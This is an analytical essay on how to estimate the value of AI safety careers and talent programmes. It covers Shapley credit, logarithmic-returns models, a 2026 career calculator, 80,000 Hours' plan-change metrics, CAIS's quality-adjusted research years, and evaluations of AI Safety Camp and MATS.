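Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divide the credit so that it adds up to the total. To calculate them, we imagine the participants joining in every possible order and average how much each one adds. When all three programmes are necessary, only the last to join adds any value. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit, or $33,333. Since this is less than the $60,000 cost, the calculation correctly shows that the combination is too expensive.

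The method also works when programmes can replace each other. Suppose the course is essential, but either of two fellowships would be enough, and the person attends both. Closing either fellowship alone would change nothing, so each fellowship has a counterfactual contribution of zero. The Shapley calculation gives two-thirds of the credit to the course and one-sixth to each fellowship.

But a donor deciding whether to keep the second fellowship open should use the counterfactual. If the first fellowship will continue and has room, the second adds nothing for this person, even though it gets one-sixth of the credit. If the donors behind the course and the career advice have already paid, the donor who funds the remaining fellowship gains $100,000 for $60,000. Shapley values are more useful when all the donors plan together, or when someone adds up the reported achievements of several programmes.

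The result also depends on who counts as a participant. In the first example, each of the three programmes has a share of a third. Including the new researcher, whose own decision was also necessary, reduces each programme's share to a quarter, and adding the eventual employer reduces it to a fifth, although the programmes have done the same work.

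## From one career to a change in risk

Models of how one more career changes the risk from AI combine the probability of a catastrophe with an assumption about how far research lowers that probability. The estimated reduction from one extra career ranges from about 2 in 100 million to about 5 in 100,000.

### Average and marginal effects

In 2022, Jordan Taylor, who was considering a career in AI safety, published a table of what such a career would be worth under different views about AI and the long-term future. In scenarios where safety work could matter, Taylor gave the research community a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided that chance by the expected number of people in the field. If the field had 1,000 people, each would get credit for a 0.01% chance of averting the disaster.

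A reader objected that this is the average effect of a researcher, when someone choosing a career needs the marginal effect. A field of 500 people should have much more than half the chance of success that a field of 1,000 has, because the first people can take the most promising problems. The reader suggested assuming that each doubling of the field's cumulative research removes a fixed fraction *r* of the remaining risk. If we simplify by counting researchers instead of research, this becomes

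risk with *N* researchers = risk with one researcher × (1 − *r*)^(log₂ *N*)

Suppose *r* is 5% and the field has 1,000 researchers. Growing from one researcher to 1,000 takes almost ten doublings, which leave 60% of the original risk. The field has removed 40%, an average of 0.040% per researcher. But the next person to join removes only about 0.0044% of the original risk, about a ninth of the average.

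The size of this correction depends on where the doublings start. If the first 100 researchers achieved nothing and the 5% reductions began only after that, the average reduction per researcher over the next 900 would be 0.017%, less than three times the 0.0062% that the next person would remove. As a share of the remaining risk, the next person's effect is 0.0074% in both cases, so a model that starts from today's risk doesn't need an estimate of what the field has achieved so far.

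The reader expected the new method to lower Taylor's results only slightly, because it values the next researcher's contribution at much less than the average but also implies that the field as a whole achieves four times as much as Taylor had assumed. Taylor added a correction in which users say how much it would matter if the community were half its size. Their answer sets how quickly returns diminish.

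Another reader doubted that anyone could write a realistic formula. A brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving the problem alone but a good chance with a whole organisation around them. In that case, the people who complete the organisation add more than those who came before them, so the marginal effect is above the average.

### Where the assumption of logarithmic returns comes from

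If every doubling of effort brings the same benefit, returns are logarithmic. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed this as a rough rule for any area with many different problems to solve. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied existential risk.

His theoretical argument starts with problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude and is unrelated to how useful the solutions are. Suppose a field has ten problems that each take about one year of work, ten that take about ten years and ten that take about 100. Each group takes ten times as much work as the last but yields roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt found a similar pattern whether researchers choose the best problems first or know nothing and work on all of them at once, although returns can diminish more slowly in the second case.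 In one example with 100 problems, doubling the resources already used from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of two under the logarithmic rule.

The evidence comes from other fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew linearly over time while the resources spent on science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt added that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year had stayed roughly constant while spending grew exponentially, though he acknowledged other causes may have contributed. He also pointed to experience curves in manufacturing, where each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage. These curves are the closest parallel to cutting the remaining risk by a fraction *r*.

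The rule is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Under a square-root rule, the next researcher adds half as much as the average researcher, rather than a ninth as much. AI safety is young enough for this to matter, although the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress. The argument also assumes that no single discovery is far more important than the rest, but some people think AI safety has one central problem to solve.

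*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) considers a single problem of unknown difficulty. If we have no idea whether a solution needs 100 years of work or 100,000, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same probability of success. One extra unit of work then adds a probability proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total past and future work on the problem before the solution is needed.

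He used this to compare safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. His colleagues' median guesses were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that work done at the time would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable. But the guesses for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. When he assumed instead that work attracts more work later, the same colleagues' guesses made work aimed at the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable.

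None of this evidence shows how large *r* is for AI safety. Cotton-Barratt's argument is about the shape of the curve, which is the same whether each doubling removes 0.1% of the risk or 10%.

### A calculator from 2026

In April 2026, Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, used these ideas to compare working on AI safety with earning to give. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) estimates how much someone would have to donate to charities recommended by GiveWell to do as much good as a new safety researcher. Hazem used an AI model for much of the calculation and the search for sources, and tried to choose sceptical inputs.

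Hazem used a 0.75% probability of an AI catastrophe. He attributed the figure to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group told him that its 2022 estimate was 25%, and Hazem could not remember where the 0.75% came from. He added a correction, left the rest of the post unchanged, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. In a 2023 study, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting real events, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and experts gave 3%.

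The career is short because he assumes that it ends when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, in about 2033. That date was also wrongly attributed: Hazem cited a Samotsvety forecast from January 2026, but the group's forecast dates from January 2023. Someone who graduates in May 2029 would have about 3.6 years to work. He gives a junior researcher 0.3 times the average output for the first two years and 0.7 times for the next two, which comes to

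2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 ≈ 1.7 years of average research

The 0.3 comes from a 1989 study of Norwegian universities, in which the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output. The study covered tenured staff, so applying the figure to new graduates assumes that they resemble the less productive half of that staff.

Hazem puts the field's total research at about 15,000 researcher-years. If the field had always grown by 21% a year and continued to do so until the start of 2033, McAleese's count of 1,100 FTEs would imply a total of about 23,000 researcher-years by then. The 604 technical FTEs alone would imply about 13,000. Hazem's estimate is therefore reasonable for technical research but low for the whole field.

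He assumes a counterfactual share of 30%, well within the range that employers' answers support. He also assumes that each doubling of research reduces risk by 5%, the low end of what the reader suggested to Taylor.

He counts future generations as well as the present one among the people at stake. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI causes extinction, the expected number of future people is 3.3 billion / 0.02 = 165 billion. He halves this because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent. Adding the 8 billion people alive today gives about 90 billion. GiveWell's best charities save a life for about $4,000.

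Together, these inputs give:

share of the field's research: 1.7 × 0.3 / 15,000 = 0.0034%

proportional fall in risk: 0.0034% × 0.074 ≈ 0.00025%

fall in the probability of catastrophe: 0.00025% × 0.75% ≈ 1.9 in 100 million

lives saved: 1.9 in 100 million × 90 billion ≈ 1,700

equivalent donation: 1,700 × $4,000 ≈ $6.8 million

If each doubling of research lowers the risk by 5%, a small percentage increase lowers it by about 0.074 times that percentage. A 1% increase, for example, lowers the risk by about 0.074%.

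Hazem published $13.6 million, twice as much. He does not explain the difference, but his other figures suggest that the calculator may have used a larger effect per doubling. A 10% effect would give $14 million. He also writes that reducing the effect to 3% lowers the required donations from $5.1 million a year to $1 million. That reduction should give about $3 million if the effect started at 5% and about $1.5 million if it started at 10%, which is closer to his figure. In a later comment, he described the effect as 7%. Or the calculator may not have halved the future population, which would give $13.1 million.

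The $5.1 million a year includes an adjustment for the chance that AGI reduces the value of a donation. A child saved by a donation might have survived anyway if AGI goes well and soon ends poverty and disease, or might live only a few more years if AGI goes badly. Hazem gives a 28.5% chance that AGI arrives during the period and goes well, in which case a donation keeps 10% of its value, and a 71.3% chance that it doesn't arrive, in which case a donation keeps all of it. A donation therefore keeps about 74% of its value on average, so a donor must give more to match the career. Dividing $13.6 million by 0.74 and by 3.6 years gives $5.1 million a year. But with the inputs as he states them, the same steps give about $2.5 million a year.

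### How the result moves

The table changes one input at a time, starting from the $6.8 million that follows from the stated inputs.

| Change | Lives saved | Equivalent donation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,700 | $6.8 million |
| Risk of 0.38% (superforecasters) | 860 | $3.4 million |
| Risk of 3% (experts) | 6,800 | $27 million |
| Risk of 25% (Samotsvety, 2022) | 57,000 | $226 million |
| 1% reduction per doubling | 330 | $1.3 million |
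| 10% reduction per doubling | 3,500 | $14 million |
| Counterfactual share of 10% | 570 | $2.3 million |
| Counterfactual share of 50% | 2,800 | $11 million |
| Other extinction risks of 0.75% per generation | 4,300 | $17 million |
| Only people alive today | 150 | $0.6 million |

A later date for AGI would change the value of the career only slightly. If AGI arrived at the start of 2040, the career would last more than ten years and produce 4.2 times as much research. But if the field kept growing by 21% a year, its total research would be 3.8 times as large, so the career would be worth only about 11% more.

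A single very low input is enough to reject AI safety as a career, because the inputs multiply, although Hazem argues that someone would have to hold many sceptical beliefs at once. If each doubling of research removed only 0.1% of the risk, the career would be worth about $130,000 in total. Two less extreme assumptions together also lower its value substantially. Someone who counts only people alive today and accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% could match the career by donating about $115,000 a year, which some well-paid professionals can afford.

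The inputs differ in how much evidence supports them. GiveWell's cost per life rests on studies of actual health programmes, and birth rates and the size of the field can at least be counted. The probability of catastrophe comes from forecasts that nobody can yet check. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects such forecasts as a guide for governments. Someone choosing a career cannot wait for better forecasts, but can check whether their choice would stay the same across the range of current ones.

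Hazem acknowledges that the effect per doubling has no empirical basis. He says the same of the chance that something else causes extinction, and calls the counterfactual share a judgement. His estimate that a donation keeps 10% of its value after AGI is also invented. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* objects to working directly in the field mainly because evidence about its effectiveness is lacking, but does not argue that the work is bad.

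It may also be wrong to change one input and leave the others alone. Raising the risk from 0.75% to 25% multiplies the result by 33 only if research can reduce the additional risk just as easily. A forecaster might give 25% because the problem looks nearly unsolvable, and so expect each doubling to achieve less. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) similarly argues that a moderate probability of a great future for humanity may combine some chance that success is almost impossible with some chance that it is very easy, and extra work matters little in either case.

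### Why another model gives a far larger effect

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures a career's effect in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe. In its logarithmic model, growing the field to an ideal workforce of 100,000 lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, and adding one person to a field of 350 averts 49 microdooms. Hazem's stated inputs give 0.019 microdooms, about 2,600 times less.

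Both models assume diminishing returns, so the gap between their results comes from their inputs. A small proportional increase in research has 31 times as large an effect in the microdoom model, mainly because that model assumes a much higher initial risk. Its new person also makes up 1/350 of the workforce, while Hazem's graduate adds half a year to 15,000, a share 84 times smaller. The microdoom model doesn't discount for inexperience or replaceability. Updating only its headcount to 1,100 would lower the result from 49 microdooms to about 16.

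The same post tries two other methods. In the first, if growth from 350 to 10,000 people reduced the risk linearly by ten percentage points, each additional person would avert ten microdooms. The second assumes that the existing 350 people have already lowered the risk by ten points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The mean is then 286 microdooms per person and the median is 31. As in Taylor's table, the average for existing people is weak evidence of what the next person will add.

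Taylor defended using the mean in such skewed distributions, arguing that newcomers don't know where they will end up and should treat themselves as a random draw. A reader replied that people can often make a reasonable guess. Someone with published research and a place on a leading doctoral programme has a much higher expected impact than someone with neither.

### Donating to AI safety instead

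Several readers thought Hazem had chosen the wrong comparison, because a person who accepts the model and wants to earn to give would donate to AI safety, not to GiveWell's charities. McAleese took the post as evidence that working in AI safety does more good than donating to it, until another reader pointed out that the post had not compared the two.

Hazem replied that he was writing for people who care about global poverty but doubt the risk from AI, and that a comparison with AI safety donations would have seemed circular to them. This justifies using GiveWell to show how much might be at stake, but the comparison doesn't help someone choose between research and earning to give, which was the decision Hazem faced.

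His inputs are enough for a rough version of the missing comparison. After subtracting the research that would have happened anyway, the career adds 1.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 years of average research. If an average researcher costs $300,000 a year to employ and every dollar pays for research that would not otherwise have happened, a donor could buy the same amount for $153,000, or about $42,000 a year over 3.6 years. If only 30% of the funded research is additional, the cost rises to about $142,000 a year. Both figures are a small fraction of $5.1 million, and neither depends on the probability of catastrophe, the effect per doubling or the number of future people.

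The donor's price would be higher under a talent constraint, but the GiveWell comparison cannot show whether one exists or how large it is.

### Research that does harm

The calculator also assumes that safety research never increases risk. Michael Dickens, a reader of the post, considered this its biggest omission. He believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to turn into products and so sped up its development. He also thought, with less confidence, that work on current models may draw people away from research that would help with much more capable systems.

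Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that the whole difficulty is making the effect positive. In his view, even worthless research does harm by taking up attention, and researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope.

Safety research can also do harm when it works as intended. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that developers may accept a higher risk than society should, because they would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a company will release a system only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. At 15%, it holds the system back, so the system endangers nobody. If safety research then lowers the risk to 9%, the company releases the system, and the risk people actually face rises from zero to 9%. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research would have lowered that risk from 15% to 9%.

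Hazem suggested modelling harm with a 90% chance that doubling the staff lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8%, only a fifth less than if research always helped. This assumes that good and bad effects are the same size. If the bad effect were nine times as large as the good one, a 10% chance of harm would cancel the benefit. One reader mentioned a Rethink Priorities model of a small AI safety project, which by default assumes a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. If good and bad effects were the same size, the expected benefit would be 60% lower than if every effect were good.

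Dickens thought people should not start a career in AI safety until they could explain why past work had been harmful and how they would avoid repeating the harm. This advice is more useful than an average risk of harm for the whole field, because someone can avoid a project that mainly makes models easier to sell but can do little about a general 10% chance of harm.

Taylor originally wrote that unforeseen harm was unlikely to outweigh the benefits, but weakened the claim after a reader listed ways it might, such as giving decision-makers a false sense of safety or spreading dangerous findings. Other calculators also leave out such harm. The one in *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI* treats progress in AI and progress in AI safety as independent, and a reader asked for it to include ways a career could backfire.

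### Very large populations and very uncertain estimates

More than 90% of the 1,700 lives in Hazem's calculation belong to people who do not yet exist, although he tried to keep their number modest. Dickens thought it was clever to use other extinction risks to limit the future population, because this counts future people without making every other input irrelevant, but he was not sure it was the right approach.

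When the assumed population is very large, it dominates the result. A reader of the microdoom post noted one estimate that 10^36 people could eventually live in the Milky Way. One microdoom would then be worth 10^30 lives, and each second of a median researcher's career would save about 10^22. The reader distrusted these figures because most research has little influence, someone else might have done the same work later, and the effects of research usually fade.

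Taylor thought it difficult to dismiss such futures. A future with a trillion times as many people still affects the average unless its probability is a trillion times smaller. But this argument applies to any work that might prevent extinction, including pandemic preparation. It can make all such work look better than saving lives today, but it gives no reason to choose one kind over another.

If the calculation leaves out population, two people who disagree about whether the future holds 10^20 or 10^40 people can still agree that a career averts ten microdooms. They may still disagree if one expects the danger to last far longer, because a microdoom is a measure of total risk, and research that makes the next ten years safer does little to reduce the risk in the thousand years after that.

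*How much does work in AI safety help the world*, which introduced an early calculator based on Cotton-Barratt's method, proposes a different test. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they seem to have a large influence over the future. If a career has much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe, the person could probably use their share of that influence better elsewhere. Hazem's stated inputs give about 1 in 53 million, which passes easily. But the calculator's creators expected its results to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude, and if this estimate is three orders of magnitude too high, the career fails the test.

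Such large errors are also a reason not to take the results at face value. Another reader of the microdoom post cited Holden Karnofsky, who argued in 2011, while at GiveWell, that even unbiased estimates of expected value should not be taken literally. An uncertain estimate should change our minds less than a precise one. Suppose we initially expected a career to do as much good as a $100,000 donation, and the calculation's error variance, measured in powers of ten, is three times the variance of that initial belief. The calculation then gets a quarter of the weight, and its estimate of $6.8 million shrinks to about $290,000. This answer depends heavily on the initial $100,000, which is no easier to justify than the effect per doubling.

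## How programmes and advisers score a change of career

Organisations that give career advice or run fellowships usually count the people whose careers they believe they changed, and rarely try to estimate how much they reduce the risk from AI. Some weight each person by how much good the change might do. 80,000 Hours has used four such measures and has been unusually open about their faults.

### Plan changes and points

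A plan change is a shift in someone's career plans that an advisory organisation believes it caused. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* reports 107 significant plan changes by December 2013. A change counted as significant if the person's confidence in pursuing some mission, cause or next step shifted by at least 20 percentage points, the person credited 80,000 Hours, and staff identified the information that had made the difference. Someone who was 55% likely to choose medical school and became 75% likely after reading an article just met the standard.

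Staff judged the cases themselves. They put the organisation's costs at about £3,500 per plan change, including the donations staff could have made if they had taken well-paid jobs instead. They assumed that people make a major career decision every four years, so the 107 changes redirected at least 107 × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 86 years of work. The team had spent 13 years of work on the project and enough money to pay for about five more. The redirected work therefore had to become only about 20% more valuable to make up for the time and money spent.

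80,000 Hours thought it was more likely to have overstated than understated its influence. About a quarter of the 107 people knew the staff personally or had worked with them, and many might have changed their plans anyway through other effective altruism groups. The count also gave every change the same weight, although 80,000 Hours expected much of the value to come from a few people.

Impact-adjusted points were meant to solve this last problem. Staff put each change into a bucket worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, according to how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much more good the person would do as a result. The score could also be negative. 80,000 Hours gave typical examples in the notes to its 2018 review:

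| Points | Typical change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone pledges to donate part of their income |
| 10 | Someone starts graduate school, aiming to work on AI safety |
| 100 | Someone becomes an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI |
| 1,000 | A similar change with about ten times the impact (one case by 2018) |

Staff originally intended 100 points to be worth very roughly $1–10 million in donations. A career change scored at 10 points often meant that the person had roughly a 10% chance of succeeding in a 100-point career. For the most valuable cases, staff interviewed the person and usually asked donors and relevant organisations to estimate the gain.

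One case from 2018 shows how much judgement the scoring required. A policy adviser in the New Zealand government had already decided to work on existential risk when he applied for advice. He later began a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University, and thought it less than 50% likely that he would have been on that path without 80,000 Hours. Otherwise, he would probably have taken a less prestigious degree in New Zealand or stayed in government, with the same long-term aim. To score the change, staff had to estimate how much more the Georgetown degree would help him achieve that aim than the alternatives would.

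### Why 80,000 Hours dropped the points

The points caused problems as a target before anyone showed that they were too high. In 2017, 80,000 Hours set out to triple its total points within a year, but the most valuable changes took one to three years to appear, and it dropped the target halfway through. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* also says that the organisation's standard for a 10-point change rose during 2018, which made its count of such changes about 20% too low.

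Ajeya Cotra of Coefficient Giving found a more serious problem when she contacted some of the people behind the highest-scoring changes in the 2018 review. She asked in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours, and some described a much smaller role for the organisation than it had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. Five changes that had scored 100 points or more did not meet the stricter standard that 80,000 Hours then adopted. Moving five people from 100 points to 10 would remove as many points as losing 450 new donors.

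80,000 Hours said the most important mistake it discovered in 2019 was misjudging its effect on people's careers. It had been too ready to believe that it could redirect a career, especially when the person already had ties to effective altruism. It had also miscounted cases in which it only sped up a change, because it ignored the skills and connections the person would have gained in the meantime. Many donors had not found the points it used to score these changes useful.

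In 2019, 80,000 Hours spent about one FTE on two replacements. The first, criteria-based plan changes (CBPCs), uses simpler rules that staff can apply quickly to many people. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Of these, 266 met the criteria, meaning they had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. If the chance were exactly 30% in every case, the 266 would amount to about 80 additional changes. Staff found 19 of the 266 highly impressive and another 69 moderately so.

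The second replacement, discounted impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs), covers the few career changes that probably account for most of the value. It measures them in years of work at the person's peak, weighted by impact, with later years counting for less. Staff base the scores on detailed case studies, which take hundreds of hours. The person who ran 80,000 Hours' impact evaluation until about the end of 2022 considered DIPYs the closest it had to a single measure of success, but listed serious faults. The results arrive years late. Two raters often disagree, and the same rater often gives different scores at different times. Most of the evidence comes from people answering questions from 80,000 Hours' own staff, who may interpret the answers too favourably. Outsiders cannot check the case studies because they are confidential.

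As of early 2023, 80,000 Hours had not analysed any new case studies since 2020. It compared its own user survey and case studies with surveys run by others, data on how people used its services, and opinions of the quality of its work, rather than relying on any single number. This makes one biased measure less likely to mislead the organisation, but gives outsiders no total to compare with its costs.

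### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and runs programmes to expand the field, published a model for comparing such programmes. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of present-day work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make an AI model fail.

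Three weights convert other people's work into this unit:

- Scientist-equivalence depends on the job. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or doctoral student as 0.1.
- Ability compares a researcher with the average in machine learning.
- Relevance compares the topic with adversarial robustness. Work on trojans, hidden behaviours planted in a model, counts as 10.

The model then adds up a participant's research over 60 years, allowing for changes in productivity, the chance of leaving AI, and the lower value it puts on later research:

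QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × total over the career of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)

The benefit of a programme is the number of QARYs its participants produce with it minus the number they would have produced without it. In CAIS's simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates who graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and, without the programme, would work on topics irrelevant to safety. If we ignore productivity, departures and discounting, the programme adds 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

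The full model gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Doctoral student on trojans, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Scientist on trojans, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
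| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event appears to be about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship, almost entirely because it cost roughly 1/1,700 as much. Its estimated benefit was about 3.5 times as large, but that estimate depends on the assumption that several hundred people at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, each shifted their later research very slightly towards topics that CAIS values. One reader examined the code and found that this came to about half a QARY per person, which seemed surprisingly high. CAIS had tried to count everyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

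If the event had a hundredth of the assumed effect, it would produce 290 QARYs per $1 million, slightly fewer than the undergraduate stipends. The 6,000-fold spread therefore mostly shows how much a tiny assumed effect on many people can raise a cheap event's score. It is also a poor guide to spending a larger budget. CAIS acknowledged that socials are hard to expand, and $1 million would pay for about 190 of them, while the conference is held once a year.

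### The weights and what they leave out

CAIS described its inputs as first guesses, most of them made second-hand after "a short moment of thought". It later adjusted them to make them consistent and to account for disagreements between its staff and outsiders. It did not discuss the Atlas figures with the fellowship's main organisers because they were too busy, so it chose optimistic inputs to try to compensate. Atlas also taught reasoning skills and had aims beyond AI safety, which the model did not count.

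Relevance can change the results most. CAIS thought that a programme's estimated benefit could differ by a factor of 1,000 between two plausible views of which topics matter. A 10% chance of moving someone to a topic worth 100 has the same effect in the model as a 1% chance of moving them to one worth 1,000, and nobody can measure which number is right. Readers also asked where the weights for jobs and ability came from. One of the modellers defended valuing a scientist at ten times a new doctoral graduate by pointing to how few graduates become scientists, and suggested that the gap in citations was probably even larger. But these comparisons support the weight only if selection and citations are good guides to how useful someone's safety research is.

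The estimates for the comparison programmes depend on equally important assumptions. CAIS assumed that the funded scientist was ten times as able as average and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one. A year's work therefore counts as 100 QARYs, which small adjustments reduce to 84. With a scientist of average ability, the same grant would produce 8.4 QARYs, or about 17 per $1 million, and the summer course would look slightly better than direct funding.

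The model also gives no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or anyone else outside research. A course that trained only operations staff would score zero, even if its graduates allowed several research teams to expand. CAIS accepted this limitation and proposed either setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other benefits or estimating how both affect a later outcome such as existential risk. Either would extend the model to other work. But the exchange rate would be another judgement, and the previous section's estimates of risk reduction are even less certain than QARYs.

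CAIS argued that an explicit model still helps because people can see which input they disagree about, and invited critics to publish their own models. This is a good reason to use a model in an argument over a grant, but little reason to trust its ranking when the inputs are guesses.

### How much sooner is better

The research discount rate is how much less a year of research is worth if it happens a year later. CAIS used 20%. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now, roughly when an undergraduate might finish a doctorate, is worth 0.8^8 ≈ 0.17, or about a sixth, of a year done today.

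CAIS gave two reasons for preferring early research. The first is that new research topics often grow exponentially, so the first people to work on them have more influence on their direction and attract others sooner. CAIS thought mechanistic interpretability might have had 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. The second is that very capable AI may arrive soon. CAIS considered it plausible that the value of research falls by as much as 30% a year, which would make one year of research now worth about 17 years of research done eight years from now.

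Diminishing returns give some support to a discount rate near 20%. If returns are logarithmic and the field grows 21% a year, the value of one more researcher falls by about 17% each year. But others think the most useful safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts than anyone has yet. Someone who believes that research gains 20% in value each year has a discount rate of minus 20%. For that person, a year of research today is worth 1/1.2^8 ≈ 0.23 of a year of research done eight years from now.

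At a 20% discount rate, ten years of steady research starting now are worth about 4.5 years of research done today, and an endless career is worth five. An endless career that starts in eight years is worth 0.84 years. Together with the adjustments for productivity and departures, discounting reduced the Atlas Fellowship's result about 70-fold, from 340 to 4.7 QARYs per $1 million. The student group's result fell only about 20-fold, because the group included doctoral students who would start contributing sooner. At very high discount rates, it ranks first among the four student programmes, and at very low ones it ties for last.

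### New researchers from AI Safety Camp

Evaluating a programme after it has run replaces some of these guesses with records of what participants did. AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024). Arb Research's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers commented on the report before publication.

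The assessment followed 101 people from three earlier camps. After the camp, 21 of them published on AI or AI safety for the first time, not counting their camp projects and follow-up work. Holton removed those with previous research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight whose careers had plausibly changed direction. In a separate survey, 24 of 249 participants replied, and four said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate is 1.6% of the 249. Holton put most weight on the publication records and estimated that 5–10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

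With 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. At the pessimistic rate of 1.6%, the range is about $38,000 to $190,000. Funding an existing researcher for a year cost about $80,000, so the camp looks like good value on the main estimate but not clearly on the pessimistic one.

In a later discussion, the assessment's author converted the result into QARYs. At $30,000 per researcher and ten QARYs each, the camp would produce 333 QARYs per $1 million. One of CAIS's modellers objected that this ignored the discount rate and the low weight on engineers. Correcting for both reduced the figure to about 75, and a three-year delay before participants start work would halve that. The revised figure would put the camp below the student group but above the summer course.

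The assessment is more careful than a placement rate, but the eight people show only that a change was plausible. The camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, and someone with no earlier publications may have been about to start publishing. The assessment also counts researchers without measuring the quality of their work. One critic argued that it should have estimated the total value of alumni's research, because a few people probably account for most of it. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that they could not measure quality.

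### What the MATS figures measure

MATS's figure is much higher, with about 80% of alumni working in the field, and according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, 10% have founded organisations. But such percentages depend on who answered and what counts as working in the field.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports a survey answered by about 80 people, or 46% of alumni. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The share of all alumni working in the field would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were, and 90% if all of them were. The true share is probably nearer the upper end, but people with successful careers in AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

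Independent research needs no employer, so it is weak evidence that the field had a job for someone. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes 36 fellows who stayed on for extra months of research. Within five months of finishing, 61% worked on AI safety full time. A third of the group were independent researchers, 22% were doing doctorates, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found employment.

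In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Because this figure combines two answers, it could include people who put the chance of that at 30% as well as people who put it at 90%. Apollo Research's founder said the organisation would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organisers also list two Apollo founders among their alumni, an example of several programmes claiming the same people.

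In a newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, alumni most often said the programme had improved their research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three total 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skills, although one person could choose several. If MATS mainly helps employers recognise good candidates, it can save them time and improve their choices without making anyone a better researcher. MATS treats these answers as an upper bound on its impact because satisfied alumni were more likely to respond.

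### Comparing fellows with rejected applicants

A placement rate shows where people went, but a programme's effect also depends on where they would have gone without it. Suppose 80 out of 100 fellows work in AI safety two years after a fellowship, and 60 would have done so anyway. The fellowship has an 80% placement rate but has added 20 people to the field.

The programme may also have helped the other 60 to start sooner. Kidd says MATS mainly aims to speed up careers, and that some of its fellows would have found jobs anyway. At CAIS's 20% discount rate, a very long career is worth five years of present research if it starts now and four if it starts next year. If the 60 started a year earlier, the programme gained the equivalent of 60 years of present research from them and 100 from the 20 additional people. The figure of 60 is slightly too high if they would have spent the extra year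 learning something useful.

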